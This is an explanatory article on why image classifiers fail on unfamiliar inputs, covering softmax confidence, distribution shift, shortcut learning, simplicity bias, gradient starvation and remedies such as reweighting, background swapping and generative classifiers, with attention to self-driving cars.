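# Why vision classifiers fail on unfamiliar inputs, and what this means for self-driving cars

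## How an image classifier works and what makes an input unfamiliar

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Most are built from neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers feed the network labelled pictures and adjust the numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. Phones use classifiers to sort photographs, hospitals use them to screen scans, and self-driving cars use them to tell a cyclist from a lamp post. Sooner or later, each of these classifiers will receive a picture unlike those it was trained on. Such a picture is unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD) in researchers' terms. For example, a classifier that recognises school buses on ordinary streets can label a bus lying on its side a snowplow.

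### From pixels to probabilities

A picture enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. A thumbnail from CIFAR-10, a research collection with ten classes, is 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. A photograph from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled images in 1,000 categories, is 150,528 numbers at the size networks commonly use.

These numbers pass through a series of layers. In a convolutional network, each unit, or "neuron", multiplies the values in a small patch of the previous layer by stored weights and adds up the products. It outputs the sum if positive and zero otherwise. The network applies the same weights across the whole picture, so a pattern produces the same response wherever it appears. Later layers combine the patterns of earlier ones. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traces this neuron by neuron in InceptionV1,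 a network that classifies ImageNet photographs. Its early layers contain detectors for edges and curves, and later ones contain detectors for wheels and floppy ears. A still later neuron responds to cars, and its weights favour windows at the top of its patch and wheels at the bottom. It presumably responds less to an upside-down car, though that is a guess based on the weights.

Olah and colleagues call their general claims speculative, and some of the neurons they found don't match a single concept. One responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A "feature" is therefore whatever pattern proved useful in training, whether or not a person would name it.

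The last layer but one holds a list of feature values for the whole picture. The final layer turns these into one score per class, called a logit, by taking a different weighted sum of the features for each class. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and $K$ is the number of classes. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression Implementation*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses a three-class example with logits of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3:

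| Class | Logit | Exponential of logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.21 |
| Chicken | 2.2 | 9.03 | 0.69 |
| Dog | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.10 |

The exponentials add up to 13.09, and dividing each by that total gives probabilities that sum to 1. The classifier outputs "chicken". Its confidence, the probability of the chosen class, is 69%.

Now suppose the picture shows a fire hydrant, which fits none of the classes, and every logit comes out 10 lower as a result: −9.0, −7.8 and −9.7. Each exponential shrinks by the same factor, about 22,000, which cancels in the division, so the result is again 69% chicken. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so strong evidence for a chicken can produce the same output as almost no evidence for any class. If the three logits were equal, each class would get a third. The probabilities have to add up to 1 over cat, chicken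 and dog because the list has no entry for "none of these".

The features a classifier learns make this forced choice worse. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier trained only to separate cars from trucks. If a dog happens to have a feature that distinguishes trucks from cars, the classifier may confidently label the dog a truck. Dogs are easy to tell from trucks, but the training didn't require the network to learn the difference.

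### What training rewards and what a test score promises

Training begins with random weights and a measure of error, normally the cross-entropy loss. For $N$ training pictures $x_i$ with correct classes $y_i$, the average loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{y_i}(x_i)$$

The loss depends only on the probability given to the correct class. If the picture in the table is a chicken, its loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If it is a dog, the loss is 2.27. If the correct class had a probability of one in a thousand, the loss would be 6.9, so confident mistakes on training pictures produce large losses.

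The training procedure calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the average loss, moves each weight slightly in that direction, and repeats this many thousands of times. When "chicken" is correct, its logit goes up in proportion to 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, while those of cat and dog go down in proportion to 0.21 and 0.10. Any feature that helps raise the correct logit or lower the others gains weight, including one that merely accompanies the object, such as the grass behind a cow. The sum in the formula includes only training pictures, so the network's response to any other picture is a by-product of fitting those.

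That by-product is often good, and statistical theory gives a reason for it under one assumption: that pictures and labels in use come from the same distribution as those in training,

$$P_{\text{test}}(X,Y) = P_{\text{train}}(X,Y)$$

A low average loss on a large enough sample is then evidence of a low expected loss over the whole distribution. It is harder to say how large a sample a modern network needs, so in practice researchers test the network on pictures they kept out of training. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains that researchers split one collection at random into a training set and a test set, which makes the assumption that both come from the same distribution true. The scenes a car meets on the road are not drawn at random from that collection. Li and colleagues regard a difference between training and use, called distribution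 shift, as the normal condition of a working system.

Suppose a classifier labels 95% of 10,000 test pictures correctly. If the pictures are a random sample from some distribution, and nobody used them to choose or tune the model, we can be 95% confident that its accuracy over that whole distribution is within about half a percentage point of 95%. This holds even if nobody understands how the network reaches its labels.

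The test score can also hide failures under rare conditions, because it is an average. If a condition appears in one picture out of 10,000, getting every such picture wrong would lower the score by only a hundredth of a percentage point. The score also doesn't show which rule the classifier uses to assign labels. A rule based on the cow and a rule based on the grass will both score well if cows in the test set stand on grass, as they did in training. Geirhos and colleagues stress that no test on data from the same distribution as the training set can tell the two rules apart.

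A classifier's accuracy on a benchmark does not guarantee similar accuracy on images from other sources. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, tested Inception-v3, a Google network with 77.45% accuracy on ImageNet, on computer renderings of 30 vehicles and street objects. When they rotated and moved the objects at random, the network labelled a median of about 3% of the views correctly. Many of these poses would never occur on the road, so the 3% figure does not estimate performance there, but it does show that a network can score 77% on ImageNet and still mislabel most images of another kind.

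### Four ways for a road scene to be unfamiliar

A car in fog looks different but is still a car. Researchers call this covariate shift, which means that the distribution of images $P(X)$ changes while the relation between image and label, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a model trained only on daytime images that is then used at night. The definition is a little idealised, since in thick enough fog the image no longer contains enough information to identify the object.

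A scene can also combine familiar things in an unfamiliar way. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, Arizona, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A self-driving car operated by Waymo made contact with the pickup, and several minutes later a second one did too. Nobody was hurt. Tow trucks and pickups are common, but this arrangement of them is rare. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) traces the problem to software that could wrongly predict how a vehicle towed this way would move. The unfamiliar combination therefore caused an error in motion prediction, and the report does not describe any wrong label.

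In other cases a correlation from the training pictures stops holding. If nearly every pedestrian in those pictures is on a zebra crossing, the stripes help to predict "pedestrian", and a classifier that relies on them will do worse with someone who steps out between parked cars. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) notes that a standard collection of celebrity faces contains very few blond men, and that models trained on it to recognise blond hair typically use the person's gender as a clue.

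A new combination of features can be hard to distinguish from a broken correlation. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a training set in which every square is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue. A red heart is a new combination for any classifier trained on this set. It also breaks the correlation between colour and shape, but that matters only if the classifier uses colour to predict shape, and one cannot tell from the picture whether it does.

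An input can also be unfamiliar because it belongs to no known class, which is usually called semantic shift. A sofa that has fallen off a lorry has no correct label if the list contains only vehicles, people and traffic signs. A better classifier could identify the car in the fog or the pedestrian between parked cars, because the correct labels are on the list. But no output can be correct for an object from a new class, as Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) observe in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*.

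Researchers don't use these terms consistently, which matters when reading claims about safety. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most work takes "out-of-distribution" (OOD) to mean new classes only. A method that detects OOD inputs in that sense may not detect images altered by fog.

### Where the familiar ends

It is difficult to decide which pictures count as unfamiliar. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for detection methods, defines them mathematically as pictures with arbitrarily small probability density under the training distribution. But nobody can write down the probability density of road scenes, and many changes are gradual. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 test pictures in steps and recorded a network's accuracy: 93.7% on the originals, then 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. No step is the obvious place to declare the pictures unfamiliar.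 At 80.4%, the network is clearly worse but still usually right. There is also no agreement on what counts as a new class. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) asks whether a sketch of a dog, or a breed absent from training, should count as new to a classifier trained to recognize dogs.

Geometry seems to offer a clearer test of whether an input is unfamiliar. We can treat each picture as a point whose coordinates are its pixel values. The convex hull of the training set is the region made up of all weighted averages of its points, like the space inside a sheet stretched tightly around them. Prediction inside the hull is called interpolation, and prediction outside it is called extrapolation. A long-standing view is that neural networks interpolate well but extrapolate badly.

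Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that this picture cannot be right, because practically every new image lies outside the hull. With one coordinate, the hull is the interval from the smallest training value to the largest, and a new value falls outside only if it is smaller or larger than all of them. With thousands of coordinates, there are vastly more directions in which a new point can lie beyond all the training points. They cite a theorem for points spread uniformly through a $d$-dimensional ball. As $d$ grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of $N$ others tends to 1 if $N > d^{-1}2^{d/2}$ and to 0 if $N$ is smaller. For the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 thumbnail, the threshold is around $10^{459}$ pictures, and the training set has 50,000. Photographs are not uniform draws from a ball, so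 the number is only a rough guide, but experiments on real images support the same conclusion.

Measuring in the network's own features instead of pixels doesn't help either, at least not directly. Balestriero and colleagues took features from a network trained on ImageNet and counted how many ImageNet test pictures fell within the hull of the training pictures. The share was 90% with 10 randomly chosen features, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. Since classifiers label most test pictures correctly, they conclude that whether a picture is inside the hull does not predict accuracy, and they call for better geometric definitions.

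Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometry but disputes what it implies. He trained small networks on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits, each with 128 neurons in its last hidden layer. He then used a second network, an autoencoder, to compress those 128 values into a few numbers and reconstruct them. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to keep the original accuracy. In that compressed space, the great majority of test pictures lay inside the hull.

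Balestriero and colleagues had already shown that compression can produce this kind of result. They used eight popular methods to compress the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which lies outside the hull of the others. In the resulting plots, the corners looked like cases of interpolation. An autoencoder is also a nonlinear compression, so Bonnasse-Gahot's result may depend partly on the coordinates he chose. His other finding seems more useful. The closer a test picture lay to training examples, the more likely the network was to label it correctly, and this closeness predicted accuracy better than the picture's position relative to the hull. The evidence covers only small networks and easy data.

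Distance in pixels is a poor guide to whether an image is novel, so another approach is to judge novelty by what the network has learned to represent. Balestriero and colleagues don't go that far, since their hull result also held for learned features, but others have. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) calls "out-of-distribution" a misnomer in many applications and makes an image's status depend on the training data, the network's architecture and the training procedure together. Guérin and colleagues go further and replace the training distribution with the model's scope, the set of all inputs that it labels correctly. This definition is exact, and it allows two networks trained on the same pictures to have different scopes. But applying it requires knowing the right answer, which a car on the road doesn't. It also groups unfamiliar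 pictures with ordinary mistakes on familiar ones.

Learned features can fail to show that an input is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. The features of the dogs overlapped heavily with those of the cats, because the network could separate cats from airplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog. As a result, many of the dogs could not be identified as unfamiliar from the network's features.

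## How learning by statistical association selects misleading features

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training distribution but fails when a feature it relies on no longer appears with the label. A classifier that labels a picture "cow" because it contains grass has learned a shortcut. The grass is a spurious feature because it appears with cows in the training pictures but doesn't make anything a cow, whereas the animal's shape is a core feature.

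Geirhos and colleagues use this idea to connect failures that had looked unrelated. One example is a classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. It did well on scans from the hospitals that supplied its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others.

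### Rules that a test score cannot tell apart

The same paper demonstrates shortcut learning with a toy experiment. The researchers trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, every star was in the top right or bottom left, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When location no longer indicated the object, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify the objects by their location instead of their appearance.

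At least three rules fit the training pictures: one based on shape, one on location, and one on the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. Nothing in the pictures indicates which rule the researchers intended. A network's design makes some rules easier to learn than others. The network in this experiment was fully connected, with a separate weight for every pixel. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same weights across the image, could not have used location as a shortcut.

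Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the training data and the test score don't determine which of several rules a model will follow. The choice of rule can make a large difference. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset made by pasting cars onto backgrounds and placing a second object beside each one. The task is to separate "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" ones, such as trucks. In training, 95% of the cars have a matching background (an alley for a sedan, a forest road for a truck), and 95% have a matching object (a fire hydrant for a sedan, a cow for a truck).

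Two of the networks they trained scored 96.6% and 96.7% when backgrounds and objects kept these frequencies. When both pointed to the wrong class, the first network scored about 10% and the second about 91%. The first was trained with CutMix, a common technique that pastes patches of one training picture into another, and the second with a method designed to counter these two shortcuts. Two networks trained the same way would probably differ less. Still, someone who saw only the first pair of scores would have had no reason to prefer the second network.

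Collecting more pictures of the same kind would not show which feature will stay reliable. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, points to a theoretical result that two different causal processes can produce exactly the same training distribution but differ in which feature will stay reliable. Someone has to supply that information from outside the labelled pictures.

### Cows, camels and the best possible classifier

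A shortcut is sometimes the correct solution to the training problem. Suppose half the training pictures show cows and half show camels. The background matches the animal in 95% of the pictures, with grass for cows and sand for camels. The classifier can also detect the animal's shape, but this cue is right only 90% of the time because some animals are distant or half hidden. Within each class, errors in the shape cue are unrelated to the background.

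The best possible classifier picks the more probable class given both cues. Because the classes are equally common and the cues are independent within each class, the odds multiply:

$$\frac{P(\text{cow}\mid \text{background, shape})}{P(\text{camel}\mid \text{background, shape})}=\frac{P(\text{background}\mid\text{cow})}{P(\text{background}\mid\text{camel})}\times\frac{P(\text{shape}\mid\text{cow})}{P(\text{shape}\mid\text{camel})}$$

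Grass contributes odds of 0.95 to 0.05, or 19:1, in favour of a cow. A cow shape contributes 0.9 to 0.1, or 9:1. Sand and a camel shape contribute the same odds in the other direction. There are four possible combinations for a picture of a cow:

| Cues in the picture | Share of cow pictures | Odds, cow to camel | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass, cow shape | 85.5% | 171:1 | Cow, 99.4% |
| Grass, camel shape | 9.5% | 19:9 | Cow, 68% |
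| Sand, cow shape | 4.5% | 9:19 | Camel, 68% |
| Sand, camel shape | 0.5% | 1:171 | Camel, 99.4% |

When background and shape suggest different animals, the classifier labels the image by its background. It therefore labels 95% of the training distribution correctly but mislabels every cow photographed on sand. In nine out of ten of those errors, the shape cue was correct, but the classifier still output "camel" with 68% confidence.

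That 68% is accurate for the training distribution. Among training pictures in which the classifier detects sand and a cow shape, 68% show camels, because camels on sand misread as cow-shaped are about twice as common as cows on sand read correctly. The classifier fails on a beach full of cows because it has learned the training distribution correctly. A better optimiser, or a million more pictures with the same frequencies, would not correct the error.

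A classifier that used only shape would be right 90% of the time on any background. But on the training distribution, and on any test set split off from it, it would score five points lower than one that used the background, so a training procedure that optimizes average performance will move away from it. Alavi proves a version of this for logistic regression, a simple kind of trained classifier. With unlimited data, the influence of each cue converges to the logarithm of the odds that the cue is right, which here is 2.94 for the background and 2.20 for shape. His preprint has a single author and discloses extensive use of AI tools in its proofs, code and experiments, which is a reason for caution, but this result is standard mathematics and easy to check.

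He also trained a real network on a similar problem. He added a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating to CIFAR-10 pictures of cats and dogs. Each mark matched the label 95% of the time, while the animals alone allowed only about 73% accuracy. The network labelled 99.2% of test pictures correctly when the marks matched the labels at the usual rate, but none correctly in the worst group, where marks matched the wrong animal.

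The cow-and-camel result depends on the accuracy assumed for each cue. If the shape cue were right 96% of the time, its odds would be 24:1, and a correctly read cow shape would outweigh the sand. In clear photographs, shape ought to be at least that accurate. The calculation therefore explains shortcuts only where the spurious feature is the better predictor in training, but networks use shortcuts in other cases too.

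### Why simple features win over better ones

Neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones. Researchers call this simplicity bias and have often praised it, since a simple rule is less likely to fit accidents of the training set. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) measures its drawbacks. The paper defines a feature's simplicity as the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. One piece, a single threshold, is enough if all positive examples have values above 0.1 and all negative ones have values below −0.1, while four are needed if the classes alternate in five bands along the feature's range.

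The researchers built examples with 50 coordinates, any one of which was enough for perfect classification. One coordinate was of the simple kind, and the other 49 had five alternating bands. To find out which ones a trained network used, they shuffled the values of chosen coordinates among the test examples, which broke the connection with the label. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the network's accuracy to chance, but shuffling the other 49 made essentially no difference, which showed that the network had ignored them.

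The researchers obtained the same result with images. Each picture had a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, with a zero above every car and a one above every truck. The networks relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle. In another experiment, they blurred the simple coordinate so that a classifier using it alone could reach at most 95% accuracy, while any of the banded coordinates still allowed 100%. The networks still relied on the simple coordinate. The best possible classifier would have used a banded coordinate instead, so faithful learning of the training distribution can't explain this failure, although it can explain the one with the cows.

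These datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues conjecture that the result extends to ordinary photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the evidence came from artificial data because it is hard to say what counts as one feature in a real photograph. They establish the bias rigorously, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

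In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) split real pictures of tissue samples, fabrics, ground surfaces and other textured material into frequency components. Low frequencies carry gradual changes such as shading, and high frequencies carry fine detail. The networks got most of their accuracy from a few of the lowest frequencies. But when the researchers removed those frequencies from both training and test pictures and trained new networks, accuracy on ordinary test pictures rose by up to 10%, which shows that the fine detail was a better guide. On CIFAR-10 the gain was only 0.6%, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the kind of image.

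### How training loses interest in the core feature

One explanation is the way the network is trained. As in the chicken example, the pressure to raise the correct logit is proportional to one minus the probability of the correct class, so with two classes the pressure from a picture of a cow starts at about 0.5. Suppose the network quickly learns to use grass, and grass alone raises the probability to 0.95. The pressure from that picture falls to 0.05, a tenth of what it was. The cow's shape is still clear in the picture, but the network now learns very little about that shape from it.

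*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name gradient starvation for this effect. Each picture of a cow on sand still produces a large gradient, but there are few of them, and a large network can fit a few pictures by memorising details peculiar to each. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* reported the first half of this process in a text classifier. The gradient from the majority examples, where the spurious feature worked, quickly vanished, while the gradient from the minority examples started high and eventually decayed.

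*Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows that a small change in the data can trigger the effect. The researchers trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, just enough for a straight line to separate the groups, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training didn't bring the curved boundary back, and neither did several standard forms of regularisation, a different optimiser or a different architecture.

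The paper also gives a formal definition. Let $z_j^*$ be the fully trained network's response to feature $j$, and let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the training data as the network represents them at the start. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0$$

The paper proves that strengthening one feature makes the network less responsive to the other when the two have unequal strength and their learning is coupled. The proof assumes a very wide network that behaves as a linear function of its weights. The paper also proposes a remedy, spectral decoupling, which penalises large logits instead of large weights. In the idealised network, this stops the learning of one feature from affecting the learning of another.

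Strength in this sense is related to what *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls availability, which is roughly how easily a network can extract and use a feature. The paper distinguishes this from predictivity, which is how well the feature indicates the label. In experiments that varied the two separately, deep networks departed from the statistically optimal use of the features and could rely more on a highly available feature than on a more predictive one. Grass is presumably very available, as it fills much of the picture and looks similar everywhere. In practice the two properties are hard to separate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the measured availability of a shortcut rises with its correlation with the label.

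Even after a classifier labels every training picture correctly, training can keep lowering the cross-entropy loss by making the logits larger. If a linear classifier can separate its training data perfectly, gradient descent then drifts towards the maximum-margin solution, the boundary farthest from the nearest training examples. Several theoretical works, including *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023), trace shortcuts to this tendency.

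Alavi's linear model shows why a large margin favours the wrong feature. Suppose grass and shape both correctly distinguish cows from camels in every training picture, but the grass signal has three times the magnitude. The maximum-margin classifier also gives grass three times the weight, so grass counts nine times as much as shape. The classifier therefore labels a cow on sand as a camel, despite its shape.

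A classifier can rely on a spurious feature even when that feature is sometimes wrong. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* describes artificial data in which the core feature alone could classify every example, the spurious feature was right 90% of the time, and about a thousand other features were noise. Logistic regression put substantial weight on the spurious feature until it had thousands of training examples. The noise features contribute to this because the classifier can use them to memorise the training examples that the spurious feature gets wrong.

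These accounts overlap more than they conflict. A simple feature is usually an available one, so the network learns it early, which leaves less training signal for learning other features. Most of the proofs concern networks much simpler than those in use, so they explain how shortcuts can arise better than they predict which one a given network will learn.

### Texture, water and patterns people do not notice

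Geirhos and colleagues illustrate reliance on texture with a picture of a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People see a cat, but standard networks label it an elephant because they treat texture as if it fully defined the object. Texture is a useful cue in ordinary photographs, where elephant skin is nearly always on an elephant. It can also be detected in small patches, whereas shape requires combining information from across the picture.

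Li, Evtimov and colleagues measured the effect with Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with the textures replaced by software and the outlines left mostly intact. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, fell from 76% to 7%. Restyling also damages some outlines, so texture can't account for the whole drop. The newer and larger models in the same study also lost at least 56 percentage points each.

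Background is easier to control, and Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds dataset has become the usual test. It shows waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto scenes of water or land. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 184 on water, and 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 on land (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026, *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*). The background therefore matches the bird 95% of the time, just as in the cow example. Researchers report accuracy for the worst of these four groups as well as the average.

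Roder and Schweighofer took a ResNet-50 already trained on other images and trained it further on these. It classified 93.6% of test pictures correctly, and 74.9% in the worst group, so it did learn something about the birds themselves. When they deleted the 240 exceptions from the training set, accuracy in the worst group fell to 33.4%.

People don't notice some predictive features. Geirhos and colleagues mention high-frequency patterns, nearly invisible to the human eye, that correlate with particular labels. This helps explain adversarial examples, which are pictures altered very slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. If the label depends on a faint pattern, changing the pattern changes the label, even though the picture looks the same to a person.

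Simplicity bias offers a related explanation. In the 50-coordinate experiment, some examples lay only 0.1 from the boundary on the simple coordinate, so a change slightly larger than 0.1 in that direction was enough to flip the label. The boundary would have been much further away if the network had used all the coordinates. Neither account is complete, and Shah and colleagues list other proposed explanations, including insufficient training data, limits on computation and the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

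### Rebalancing the training data

One remedy is to give the rare combinations of animal and background more weight in training. If every cow on sand and every camel on grass counted 19 times, the background would contribute odds of 1:1, and the best classifier would rely on shape. Several methods take a similar approach. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the loss on whichever group has the highest loss. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer, using a set with equal numbers from each group.

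Roder and Schweighofer compared these methods with one of their own, which pastes the birds onto new backgrounds. They ran each method with and without the 240 exceptions in the training set:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy with exceptions | Worst-group accuracy without exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Background swapping | about 93% | about 92% |

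Retraining the last layer works very well when the training data include exceptions to the misleading association, but it makes the problem worse when they don't, because reweighting can't balance a group that has no examples.

Since DFR fixes the problem by changing only the last layer, the earlier layers must already have contained the bird's features, and the last layer was giving them too little weight. Whether the earlier layers contain the right features seems to depend on prior training. On his own variant of Waterbirds, Alavi retrained just the last layer of a pretrained network on edited pictures and reached 95.7% accuracy in the worst group. On his cats and dogs, with a network trained from scratch, the same approach reached only 19%, because that network had never learned to represent the animals properly and the last layer had nothing to use.

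Most rebalancing methods also require engineers to know which training pictures are the exceptions. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that this information is rarely available and that labelling by hand is often infeasible. They also point out that engineers choose a method's settings by checking it on held-out pictures, and if those contain only a handful of exceptions, the choice depends partly on luck. Many published results come from validation sets with plenty of exceptions, which makes the methods look better than they are.

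According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), simplicity bias can make a network perform worse on some groups than on others, even when the data is balanced and has no obvious shortcut, because some groups are harder for the network to learn.

Background swapping creates exceptions artificially, so the original training data doesn't need to contain them. Roder and Schweighofer marked the bird in 287 pictures, about 5% of the training data, with a coarse grid of patches. They used these marked pictures to train a second network that finds the bird in the rest. Software then cuts out each bird, fills the hole in the background, and pastes birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds. The quality of the filling hardly matters, but cutting off parts of the bird lowers accuracy sharply.

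The researchers also tested background swapping on synthetic pictures of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in four settings, from city streets to off-road tracks. The test pictures swapped the usual pairings of vehicle and setting. Accuracy in the worst group was 9.5% with standard training and 87.2% with background swapping.

The method works because someone already knew that the background was the problem and that the object could be separated from it. It also requires edits that keep the label correct. Alavi simulated an automatic editor that sometimes replaced the bird with one of the other class but kept the old label. When the pictures contained a second shortcut and the edits otherwise changed only the background, a 5% rate of these errors lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%.

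### When removing one shortcut strengthens another

Real photographs contain many spurious features, and reducing a classifier's reliance on one can increase its reliance on the others. Li, Evtimov and colleagues call this a Whac-A-Mole problem, after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. On the UrbanCars dataset, a classifier with standard training lost 15 points of accuracy when only the background was misleading, 11 when only the object was, and 69 when both were.

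They then applied remedies that used labels for only one of the two spurious features. Group DRO with background labels cut the loss from a misleading background to about 4 points, but the loss from a misleading object rose from 11 to 27. Discarding training pictures until the groups, defined using object labels, were equal in size eliminated the loss from misleading objects but quadrupled the loss from misleading backgrounds, from 15 points to 60.

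A second spurious feature in the cow-and-camel example shows how this can happen. Suppose pictures also carry a watermark that matches the animal 95% of the time. For a cow on sand with the usual cow watermark, the shape gives odds of 9:1 for "cow", the watermark gives 19:1 for "cow", and the sand gives 19:1 for "camel". The watermark and the sand cancel out, leaving odds of 9:1 for "cow", so the classifier is right. If engineers stop the classifier from using the watermark, the sand outweighs the shape again and the classifier says "camel".

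In Alavi's linear model, removing reliance on one misleading feature can lower a group's accuracy, but never the worst group's. He checked this on bird photographs in which both the background and the watermark could mislead. Removing reliance on the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading, but raised the worst group's accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Removing reliance on both raised the worst group's accuracy to 98.2%. On this evidence, a partial remedy is usually still worth having, though it will introduce errors on pictures that the classifier used to get right.

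The evidence from ImageNet is less clear. Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every test picture lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 49.4%, and every other model they tested also lost accuracy. Nobody seems to have noticed this shortcut before, although ImageNet is one of the most heavily studied image collections. Remedies that need a list of shortcuts in advance may therefore miss others like it.

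However, the claim that ordinary remedies make ImageNet shortcuts worse rests on small differences. For example, a watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points after training with altered textures, compared with 30 points without that training. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so the six-point difference is three pictures. The UrbanCars results are much stronger evidence for the effect.

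Spectral decoupling, the remedy from the theory of gradient starvation, had mixed results in these tests. On UrbanCars, it reduced the accuracy drop caused by a misleading object from 11 points to 4, but the drop caused by a misleading background barely changed. Li, Evtimov and colleagues' own method did best overall. It trains several last layers, each on pictures with one kind of edit, and another classifier that sets the weight of each layer. When the object and background were both misleading, its accuracy fell by only 6 points. But engineers using the method have to know which kinds of shortcut to edit.

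### Classifiers that model the whole picture

All the classifiers so far are discriminative, which means that they learn the probability of a label given a picture, $p(y \mid x)$. Any feature that separates the classes will do. A generative classifier learns $p(x \mid y)$ instead, the probability of the picture given each label, and gets the label from Bayes' rule:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$$

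To model pictures of cows well, a generative classifier has to account for the cow as well as the grass. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* builds these classifiers from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To classify a bird photo, the software adds noise to it, has the model remove the noise once given the label "landbird" and once given "waterbird", and picks the label that gives the smaller error. It repeats this with many samples of noise. For text, the researchers used a language model in a similar way.

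They compared the two kinds of classifier on five tests of distribution shift. The figures are accuracies for the worst group or, for the tissue slides, for a hospital absent from training:

| Test | Standard training | Best other remedy tested | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| Hair colour in celebrity faces | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Tissue slides | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
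| Satellite images | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| Toxic comments (text) | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

None of the methods in this comparison received information about which examples were the exceptions. The generative image model had 395 million adjustable numbers, against 26 million for the smallest model it was compared with. But larger discriminative networks did no better than smaller ones on Waterbirds, and for text the generative model was smaller than the discriminative one. The gain therefore seems to come from the training objective rather than model size.

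The generative classifier gained almost nothing on celebrity faces. On toxic comments it did better on its worst group, but its ordinary accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%. The researchers trained every model from scratch to make the comparison fair, but the 79.4% on Waterbirds is less impressive than it looks, because Roder and Schweighofer's pretrained network reached 74.9% with no remedy and 90.7% with a retrained last layer. Labelling one picture also takes many passes through a large model for each possible class, and the researchers describe this much computation as impractical at present.

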